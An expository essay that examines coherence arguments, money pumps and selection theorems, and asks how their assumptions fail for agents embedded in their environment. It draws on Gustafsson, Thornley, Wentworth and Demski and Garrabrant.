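# Coherence and selection theorems when the agent is part of its environment

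## What the theorems claim and the three assumptions they share

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences or beliefs break certain rules will, in some situation, lose something it values for nothing. A selection theorem is a result about what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, market competition or the training of a computer program, favours in some class of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a piece of software. Many writers use coherence arguments to support selection theorems. They reason that if preferences that break the rules make an agent lose things it values, a process that rewards success should weed out such agents, and the survivors should behave like maximizers of expected utility, which is the average numerical value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

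Most versions of this reasoning model the agent as standing outside the world and placing bets on it. Real agents are embedded, meaning that they are made of the same stuff as their environment, which can read, change or destroy them. Whether the classical conclusions hold for embedded agents depends on which features of the outside-agent model each proof uses.

### Four axioms and one theorem

The usual starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The theorem has four axioms:

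- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A as one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

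All of these can be disputed. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, but Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, doubt that a reasonable agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who would refuse every gamble that risks death for ten dollars, although the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

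A famous counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 to also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400.

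Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always ranks lotteries by p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, where the p's are the probabilities and the o's the outcomes. The function also measures how far apart the outcomes are in the agent's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u is 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, it must be 3/4 for Bangkok. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so values of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well.

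A result of this kind is a representation theorem. It shows that an observer can describe the agent as if it were maximizing an average. The agent does not have to calculate anything, and nothing inside it has to correspond to u. The theorem also does not restrict what may count as an outcome. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer if its utility is 1 for making exactly those twitches in exactly those circumstances and 0 for everything else. The theorem rules out behaviour only after someone has fixed a list of outcomes coarse enough that some behaviour would not maximize any utility function over them.

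### From "dominated" to "selected against"

The theorem also does not establish that agents that break the axioms lose anything. Predicting which agents exist from the axioms takes a further argument with two steps. First, agents that break the axioms will in some situation follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in some. Second, a selection process removes agents that follow dominated strategies. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) argues briefly that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may, over time, favour agents that an observer can model well as maximizers.

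The first step is weaker than many authors have assumed. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) correctly argues that none of the theorems AI safety writers usually cite for it establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that lose whatever happens, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem, a result in statistics, does link undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining support for the first step is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. This argument relies on premises about which trades the agent is offered and how it plans for them, and those premises can be false.

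Step two brings in three requirements of its own: a score, a supply of better variants, and a process able to find them.

The score matters because a dominated strategy leaves the agent with less of what it values, whereas evolution selects for offspring and a market selects for money. A collector who keeps swapping pictures she loves for pictures she loves less is worse off by her own standards, but if the pictures fetch the same price, no competitor gains on her. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a beginner's guide, explicitly assumes that the environment selects on a single interchangeable, measurable resource. It acknowledges that such resources are hard to find at the physical level. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a label that biologists apply to living things and has no direct physical counterpart.

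The best evidence for the other two requirements comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how the shares of different strategies in a population change with their payoffs. In its basic model, the replicator dynamic, the share xᵢ of the population playing strategy i changes at the rate xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), where Fᵢ is the strategy's current payoff and F̄ is the population's average payoff. Suppose strategy j earns more than strategy i whatever the rest of the population does. The logarithm of the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ then changes at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ, which is always negative and never comes close to zero, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and strategy i dies out. This proves step two for any starting point at which every strategy has some players. The proof doesn't extend to other starting points, because the replicator dynamic never introduces a strategy that nobody plays, and a dominated strategy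 can survive if the better one is missing.

Letting agents also try out new strategies can make matters worse. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved that for every deterministic dynamic meeting four mild conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. The conditions are that the population changes smoothly with payoffs and shares, that growth goes together with higher payoffs away from equilibrium, that the population comes to rest only where nobody could gain by switching, and that an unused strategy starts to attract players if it would be the best reply.

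Hofbauer and Sandholm's simplest example starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Under the dynamics they consider, the population never settles, and each strategy becomes common in turn. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" that copies scissors but has a slightly lower payoff. When paper is common, scissors and its twin both do well, and players leaving paper adopt both. Players of the twin switch to scissors only slowly, because the gain is small, and more players adopt the twin the next time paper is common. The twin's share therefore rises above one sixth infinitely often. In numerical runs, dominated strategies survived even when their payoff disadvantage was not small.

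Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, traced the survival of dominated strategies to an advantage for rare strategies and found that it also occurs under pure imitation. Suppose a person who is thinking of switching meets several others, notes which strategies they use and picks one from the list. Rare strategies are then picked disproportionately often relative to how many people use them, which can make up for a lower payoff. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a condition on how growth rates depend on payoffs, called convex monotonicity, that is sufficient and essentially necessary for selection to eliminate strictly dominated strategies. The replicator dynamic satisfies this condition, but many plausible processes don't.

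So step two yields a tendency whose strength depends on the process. Grace reaches a similar view by considering how incoherence could matter to a real agent. She names three routes: the agent may reform itself, its makers or the process that produces it may favor coherent designs, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Each route creates an incentive for coherence but doesn't guarantee it. As evidence that the incentive can be weak, she points out that humans still give the inconsistent answers Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years as a species.

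### Wentworth's programme

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth named the general study of such questions. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he asked for results about the "type signature" of the agents that a selection process produces. In programming, a type signature describes what kind of data a function takes in and gives out. For an agent, it covers the agent's parts and how to represent them (as a utility function or a probability distribution, for example), what passes between those parts and between the agent and its environment, and how this abstract description relates to the physical system that carries it out. A selection theorem assumes some of this and derives the rest. A proof that every strategy outside some class is dominated counts as a selection theorem even if it doesn't mention selection, provided that some process finds the dominating strategy.

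Wentworth used coherence theorems as his main illustration, on a reading of them that Thornley would reject, and he stated their assumptions openly. The agent's utilities and probabilities apply to "bet outcomes" that the environment has already defined, and the agent interacts with its environment only through those bets. The Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on each of a series of bets, has the same restriction. DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of Wentworth's essay, added that the theorems also assume preferences that never change, do not depend on how the agent reached its current situation, and make every pair of options comparable. Humans do not reliably satisfy any of these further assumptions.

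The programme has since produced theorems about an agent's internal structure, whereas coherence arguments cover only its behaviour. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that agents with low average regret (the shortfall from the best achievable performance) must contain a world model, meaning internal structure from which predictions about the environment can be read off, and a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

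### The player and the robot

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explained what the picture of bets leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of it. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to improve. Because her environment contains her, she has no such function to feed inputs into.

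Four differences follow, and Demski and Garrabrant treat them as aspects of one problem. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and alter herself. She is made of parts similar to everything around her, and those parts can break or work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself.

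Even simple choices become difficult for Emmy. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten. To compare her options, she needs the expected result of taking the five. The standard formula divides by the probability that she takes the five, which is zero, so the result is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that relies on proof instead of probability. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true, because in logic a conditional with a false first half is always true. The agent can therefore prove that if the claim that $5 pays more is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that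 can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5 without making an error of logic.

### Three assumptions, and a shopkeeper

Three assumptions separate Alexei's situation from Emmy's. As an illustration, a woman runs the only general shop in a small town, buying from wholesalers and selling to her neighbours.

The theorems assume a **fixed interface** between agent and environment. An interface is the set of channels, usually actions out and observations in, through which a model lets the two affect each other. It is fixed if those channels never change and the two affect each other in no other way. If the agent were replaced by another that took the same actions after the same observations, the environment would have to respond exactly as before. Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities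 from preferences, includes this assumption in its definition of a state. Steele and Stefánsson explain that a "state of the world" in his system is a feature of the world that the agent has no control over. The shopkeeper fails the replacement test whenever a wholesaler can tell from her face, or from her empty shelves, how much she would pay. His price then depends on what she is prepared to pay as well as what she offers, so a calmer woman making the same opening offer would get a better price.

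**An outcome space that excludes the agent.** The outcome space is the set of results over which a model defines preferences or scores. It excludes the agent if no outcome includes any fact about the agent's own preferences, beliefs, workings or survival. For example, a model of a shopkeeper excludes her if its outcomes record only the money in the till on 31 December. But a year of trading also determines whether the shop survives, and it may change the shopkeeper's main goal from feeding the town to beating the wholesaler.

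A theorist can always answer by including such facts in the descriptions of outcomes. But the more detailed the outcomes are, the less behaviour the axioms rule out, as Shah's example of the twitching creature illustrates. Savage's theorem has a further difficulty because it requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, and the shopkeeper values a crate of brandy differently once she has taken to drink.

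**Independent choices.** Choices are independent if what the agent chooses now doesn't change its later options, their odds, or the agent itself. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not need this assumption, since it describes a single ranking at a single moment. Money pumps and repeated bets do need it, because they require the second trade to be offered on the terms that held before the first. Those terms rarely hold for a shopkeeper in a small town. If she buys up the sugar on Monday, sugar costs more on Tuesday. If she spends her roof repair money on stock, what she can sell later depends on the next storm.

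Ordinary decision theory can handle many such links by having the agent choose a policy, a complete rule for what to do after every possible history, instead of choosing one act at a time. Its conclusions then apply to whole policies, and a single choice within a good policy may look foolish on its own. This approach also assumes that the agent will still be willing to follow the policy later.

When an assumption fails, the original proof no longer applies, but its conclusion may still be true. Suppose the shopkeeper has circular preferences among three brands of tea. In the textbook argument, she pays a penny at each swap and goes around the circle indefinitely. In the town, her purchases change the prices, so the third swap may no longer be available and she may never complete the circle. Or the wholesaler may notice the pattern and charge her a pound instead.

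An agent can be "embedded" in two senses here. It can be physically part of the world, so that others can inspect, alter or destroy it, or it can be part of what determines which agents a selection process favours. The feeble twin is embedded only in the second sense. The players in that game have no bodies and act only by choosing from a fixed set of strategies, but their payoffs depend on what the population is playing, and they make up that population. A rover alone on another planet is embedded only in the first sense, because it can wreck its own circuits but can't affect which designs its environment favours.

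The shopkeeper is embedded in both ways. A steel door and a locked ledger would protect her from thieves and prying wholesalers, but they wouldn't stop her own actions from changing which shops prosper. If she sells bread below cost until the baker closes, the shops that prosper afterward will be those suited to a town without a baker, and hers may not be among them.

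## A trader with inconsistent or incomplete preferences

In the textbook money pump, a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least a cent to swap a good for one she prefers. She starts with C, and a dealer offers her B for C and a cent. He then offers her A for B and a cent, and finally C for A and a cent. She accepts each trade because she prefers what she is getting, but she ends up with C again and three cents less. She loses another three cents each time the dealer repeats the cycle.

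People can arrive at cyclic preferences by sensible steps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious of any two neighbouring ranks because the difference in pay is small, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. If a dean charges him $20 for each swap to a post he prefers, he will have paid $60 by the time he returns to his original post.

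### A trader who sees the offers coming

The trader loses three cents only if she treats each offer as though it were the last. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards. At the third offer she would trade A for C, so accepting the second would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first therefore leaves her with B for a cent, which she prefers to C, so she makes that one trade and stops.

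Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats this version, and replies with one in which the payment comes first. The dealer announces three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays a cent and keeps C.
2. She swaps C for A.
3. She swaps C for B.

If she reached the last offer, she would take B. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between A and B, and would take A. At the first offer she is choosing between A and C minus a cent. She prefers the second, so she pays for what she already owned, even though she knew which offers were coming. The argument assumes only that she trusts her own judgement at points she could reach without making a mistake. Gustafsson raises the loss to more than a million dollars by adding more rounds.

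The argument still assumes that the dealer can make these offers, that the trader's preferences stay fixed while he makes them, and that refusing everything leaves her with C. Gustafsson also assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, and not on what the trader gave up earlier. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, and he holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. A selection process acts only on situations that occur, so a prediction about which traders survive must also assume that they meet such dealers.

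Gustafsson constructs a separate money pump for violations of independence, which works on preferences like those Allais described. Suppose someone prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She holds a ticket for the 33% chance, in a lottery that gives her a 34% chance of reaching a second draw and then a 33-in-34 chance of winning the money. Before the first draw, a dealer offers to go away if she pays him a cent. If she refuses and reaches the second draw, he will offer her $2,400 for the ticket, and she knows that she will accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives her a 34% chance of $2,400, which she likes less than her ticket minus a cent. So she pays, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

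Gustafsson claims only that violating continuity exposes an agent to something close to a money pump. A person who will accept no risk of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. This is not quite a money pump, because the dealer gives up a very small amount in return.

### Goods that she cannot compare

These traders could rank everything the dealer offered them. Thornley describes someone who can't, a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two piles of ten dollars, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. A lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved is called a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

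The trader prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A-minus), and she cannot compare either with the album (B). She starts with the egg. The dealer offers her the album for it, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no reason to refuse either offer, but if she accepts both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

But nothing compels her to accept, and the dealer may end up having only swapped an album for an egg. To build a pump that does compel her, Gustafsson first argues for a principle of precaution, which forbids turning down an option for the sake of a later choice that could leave you with something worse than that option but nothing better. He reasons that the sequence from A to B to A-minus is irrational, so one of its steps must be. The second step can't be irrational, because by then A is gone and the trader does not prefer B to A-minus,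 so the first must be. Whether the first step is irrational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so it is irrational even if she would have refused the second trade and kept the album.

The dealer now makes four offers to a trader who holds the egg, and again the dealing ends when she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
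4. She pays $1 and swaps the egg for the album.

At the fourth offer she might either accept or refuse, since she has a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less a dollar and can't get her anything she prefers to the album, so the precautionary choice is to take the album. At the second offer she chooses between the album and the egg less two dollars. She has no preference between them, so she might pay. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her two dollars and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg less one dollar, so the precautionary choice is to pay the one dollar.

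Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for the standard form of independence and for continuity all rely on completeness, though his argument against cyclic preferences does not. So if the trader can keep her preferences incomplete without loss, money-pump arguments do not establish that she maximizes expected utility.

### An escape that depends on memory

Thornley's answer is that the trader should never choose an option worse than one she previously turned down. If she gave up the egg for the album, she will not buy the egg back at a loss of a dollar, because that is worse than keeping the egg, which she turned down. The rule also blocks the four-offer pump. Having refused to pay one dollar, she will not pay two, so she has nothing to take precautions against.

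Thornley shows that the rule never makes her act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she plans backwards. Suppose that she turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z. The rule could hurt her only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and so left her with Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and a trader who planned ahead would have taken X.

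As first stated, the rule was too strict. Suppose the trader refuses to sell a lottery ticket for $10 because it may win $100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers her $9 for it as a souvenir. The rule absurdly forbids the sale, because $9 is worse than the $10 she turned down. Thornley accepted an amendment under which a past refusal restricts her choices only if she has learned nothing relevant since.

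Thornley's critics raised deeper objections. One was that each remembered refusal further restricts the trader's later choices, until she appears to an observer to have a complete ranking. Thornley agrees that a long and varied history could have this effect, but it may never happen. A trader who once chose the egg over the album must refuse the album minus a dollar, yet she can still choose either the egg or the album plus a dollar. Another objection was that anyone who can build a trader with gaps in her preferences can build an equally capable one that has a tie-breaking rule and doesn't need to remember refusals. That may give a designer a reason to prefer complete preferences, but it doesn't show that gaps make the trader worse off.

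The need for foresight is a more serious weakness. Suppose that a trader prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If she is offered a free choice between A and C, she may take C. If the dealer then offers to swap C for B for a cent, and B for A for another cent, she can end up with A but two cents poorer than if she had chosen it at the start. With foresight, she picks A immediately. Without foresight, Thornley's rule saves her the two cents only by making her refuse B, which she prefers to C. Thornley has conceded that real agents may not know what offers are coming, and that this gives some reason to expect transitive preferences.

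Formal work has specified more precisely how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argued that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. It requires only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start through a strict preference. He proposed a rule of choice for such preferences, Strong Maximality. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended the idea to sequences of choices and derived conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences is unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic, a stronger condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares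 whole plans and takes into account its earlier judgements of them. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only makes the agent lose its freedom earlier, because it in effect fills the gaps in its preferences at the outset instead of one at a time as history accumulates.

All these rules depend on the trader's past choices. Suppose two traders with the same tastes each hold the album and are offered the egg less a dollar for it. The one who gave up the egg to get the album refuses, but the one who inherited the album may accept. Their goods, tastes and offers are the same, so a ranking of goods can't explain the difference. The first trader refuses because of a record of her earlier trade, stored inside her, and only that record protects her from ending up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

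Gustafsson regards such a record as irrelevant to what she should do. Once the egg is gone it is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in breaking a plan whose original purpose no longer applies. This is defensible as a claim about rationality, but it isn't enough to predict how agents will behave, because an agent may have the disposition that Gustafsson considers unnecessary and so keep its dollar.

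### Traders as committees

Wentworth had already connected gaps in preferences with internal state. *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a diner who likes plain pizza least and pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best. If he has a pizza with only one of these toppings, he won't swap it for a pizza with only the other. No utility function over pizzas describes him, since giving the two single-topping pizzas equal value would make him willing to swap them. He behaves exactly like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change.

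This works for any finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each committee member has a utility function, so each option can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per member. The system accepts a trade only if it lowers nobody's utility. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that reproduces a given set of preferences its order dimension. On this account, an agent that never throws anything away need not maximize one utility function. Its behaviour only has to be Pareto-optimal for several, meaning that no available change would raise one without lowering another.

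Internal state makes the generalization useful. Suppose that a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. His preferences look contradictory to an observer who ignores his route. Wentworth removes the contradiction by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. Nobody can offer the traveller a trade between them, because he can't change where he came from. No bet or trade can therefore reveal a preference between the two states, and he loses nothing by lacking one. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer because their wealth is distributed differently.

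Thornley's trader fits this description. Her full state consists of what she holds and what she has refused. Holding an album after giving up an egg is therefore a different state from holding an inherited album, and no trade can move her from one to the other.

A committee with vetoes can still miss a certain gain. Suppose the trader holds the egg, and the dealer offers to swap it for the album, then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If one member vetoes the first swap, the trader never gets to the second swap or the free dollar. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) presents a disagreement about this problem between two speakers, N and J. N expects competent systems to avoid path-dependent preferences so that they do not pass up certain gains. J replies that real systems often meet the weak condition that nobody can pump them, but much more rarely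 meet the strong condition that they take every certain gain.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the committee's members would do better by signing a contract. Two people must share a pizza, and strangers will offer them a few random swaps. Each can veto any swap. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
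|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would leave him worse off by 1 and David better off by 2. David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave him worse off by 1 and John better off by 2. If each gives up his veto and both swaps take place, the pizza goes from mushroom to pepperoni and each man gains 1. The pair also has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

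The contract has to allow for how often each swap comes up. If swaps from anchovy to pepperoni are three times as common, David gains 2 for every 3 he loses. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomizing before trading begins. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with some probability, which is one third in this simple case. The expected amount of anchovy then stays the same, and some mushroom turns into pepperoni. They conclude that whenever a system prefers one option to another and can compare neither with a third, it has an incentive to complete its preferences by contract, commitment or changing itself.

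They also list the argument's weaknesses. The committee ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it signs a contract, which makes most sense if the contract comes from a designer or from evolution. The committee's members must agree about which offers are likely. Once they trade strategically, for example by accepting a bad pizza because they expect someone to want it, the value of each pizza changes with time and information.

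Thornley answered with a further rule that lets a trader make the first of two swaps when she can see that the pair leads to a sure gain. A trader with foresight can then collect the free dollar without completing her preferences. A trader without foresight may not benefit from completing them. Suppose she is equally likely to be in a situation where choosing A means missing an improved A or in one where choosing B means missing an improved B. If she picks A with probability p, she misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so committing to A or to B gains her nothing. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore found an incentive to complete preferences when the designer knows more than the trader about which offers are coming, but they have not shown that every undominated trader has a single utility function.

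### When the dealer can reach the record

So far the dealer has only traded goods. But if the trader is embedded, her memory is also an object in the world, such as a notebook, a pattern in her brain or a file on the dealer's own computer, and the dealer may be able to change it.

Suppose he can erase her record of refusals. Once she has swapped the egg for the album and he has deleted the entry, she no longer has any reason to refuse the egg less a dollar. She doesn't have to accept, but he can keep asking. If she accepts each swap between incomparable goods half the time, he needs an average of two offers to move her to the album and two more to move her back, so he collects a dollar for every four offers on average. He can also charge for the swap in each direction. She then has less money whichever good she holds, and if the gap in her preferences between the two goods doesn't depend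 on her total wealth, she never comes to prefer one to the other. This makes her about as exploitable as the trader with cyclic preferences.

The dealer can also defeat the rule by planting a false memory. If the trader remembers refusing the album plus a thousand dollars, then the album she holds and the album plus five dollars are both worse than something she thinks she turned down. The rule therefore forbids both of her options and gives her no guidance.

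Complete preferences without a cycle protect the trader against both tricks, because she doesn't need to consult a record. This advantage for embedded agents is missing from the usual arguments for completeness. It is limited, however, because a dealer who can edit her memory can perhaps edit her preferences too.

A trade may also alter the trader without anyone intending it. Suppose that a woman in the city prefers the country and pays to move. Rural life gives her a taste for theatres, and she pays to move back. At each moment her preferences are complete and transitive, and she still goes in a circle and loses money each time. Gustafsson excludes such cases by holding preferences constant throughout the dealing, as he must, since otherwise a loss would prove nothing about the preferences that preceded it. The exclusion applies in reverse as well. A trader with circular preferences who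 notices her first loss may change her mind before the second lap. Gustafsson counts that as a success for his argument, because she had to abandon the cycle to escape. It does limit what an observer should expect to see, which is a short episode of loss and not an endless one. (Agents that deliberately rewrite themselves to become coherent raise further problems.)

Finally, every money pump assumes that the trader can walk away. Gustafsson defines exploitation by comparison with a plan of refusing all offers and keeping what one has. That plan isn't available to an agent when others can take its possessions without its consent. Such an agent may lose everything even if its preferences are perfectly coherent, so incoherence is at most one of many ways to suffer losses.

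### What counts as an outcome

The traveller between New York and Boston looked inconsistent until Wentworth redescribed his options. We can redescribe the options in any apparent cycle, and doing so is sometimes plainly right. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home makes him a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering, because "home" then covers two different outcomes. Similarly, Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped its passengers. A traveller who flies out and home again has paid to end up where she started, but she wanted the trip.

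Anyone who applies a coherence theorem therefore has to decide what counts as an outcome, and both options have a drawback. If outcomes record only goods and money, the theorem rules out a lot of behaviour, but an agent may count as inconsistent about something it never cared about. The passenger looks like a victim, and Thornley's trader seems to have no stable attitude to eggs. If outcomes also record the agent's memory, its past offers and everything it did, the theorem misdescribes no one, but, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, it no longer rules anything out. Even the woman who loses three cents each time she goes around the circle is then a maximizer who values going around it.

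Shah makes the same point with the example of a twitching creature, and uses it to argue against the claim that intelligent machines must pursue goals. Not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but says Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

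As a compromise, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Cowardice counts as such a difference, but "the egg, when I could have had it for a dollar less" does not, because he thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. The proposal restores content to the axioms, and he acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory of choice. But it cannot support a prediction, because evolution or a programmer may well produce agents that care about differences he thinks it irrational to care about, and his money pumps would not work on them.

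Grace accepts that coherence alone implies nothing about goals and argues instead from how agents change over time. In her view, agents begin with some rough concern for things in the world, which they pursue inconsistently, rather than as perfect maximizers of arbitrary histories. The pressures towards coherence that she identifies push them to pursue that concern more consistently. Her argument establishes the direction of change for agents that already care about familiar kinds of outcomes, but not the strength of the pressures. It also doesn't rule out an agent that began by caring about histories.

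In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) give a mathematical reply that involves no dealer. In their model, an agent moves from state to state over a fixed number of steps, chance plays no role, and only the final state has value. Suppose that a trader can swap freely between A and B every day for ten days, that only her holding on the last day matters, and that her policy is to keep whatever she has. If she starts with A, she ends with A even though she could have ended with B, so her policy is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B. If she starts with B, the same reasoning shows that B must be worth at least as much as A. Her policy is therefore optimal only if A and B are worth the same.

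The general theorem extends this to chains. If a policy sometimes leads to one final state and sometimes to another when both were within reach, any values that make the policy optimal must rate those two states equally. A policy whose inconsistencies connect all the final states is therefore optimal only if every final state is equally good, in which case the agent's choices don't matter. Any other policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal. Wentworth and Lorell add that a version holds for nearly optimal agents, since a small shortfall from the best result allows only a small difference in value.

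The trader who keeps whatever she has behaves exactly like the pizza committee. *Why Subagents?* called such preferences consistent because nobody could money-pump them. The toy theorem, which judges behaviour by the final state, classes the same behaviour as pointless. Both conclusions are correct, because staying put loses nothing relative to the starting point but can't be the best way to reach any particular final state.

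The theorem assumes that nothing before the end has value. If earlier steps can also carry rewards, any policy can again be made optimal by rewarding whatever the agent does at each step heavily enough to outweigh the future. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence constrains an agent's behavior when it acts now for the sake of something far away in time or space, but constrains it very little when the agent cares about what it is doing at the moment. They compare coherence to an electric field, which can take any form where there are charges but obeys strict equations in empty space.

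This establishes more than Grace's reply does, because it identifies a class of agents whose behaviour the theorem restricts whether or not anyone tries to exploit them. It does so by choosing the first way of describing outcomes, but the restriction still depends on what a final state includes. If a final state includes a complete record of how the agent got there, the theorist can assign 1 to every final state that the agent's policy produces and 0 to all the others, so any policy is optimal for some set of non-uniform values. One reader complained for this reason that the theorem assumes most of what a coherence argument sets out to prove. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its current state and has no memory apart from it, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its state. The theorem does not cover an agent such as Thornley's trader,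 whose behaviour depends on a private record, unless that record counts as part of the state. If it does, her choices need not reveal any inconsistency.

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) objects to the idea that an agent first assigns a number to every complete description of the world and then averages those numbers. An agent smaller than its world can't hold even one such description. Requiring that the agent be able to compute the number also rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose someone wants a certain button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. While the button remains unpressed, no finite stretch of history settles whether the world is worth 1, because the button will eventually be pressed, or 0, because it never will be. She can still prefer that someone press it, and revise her expectations as time passes.

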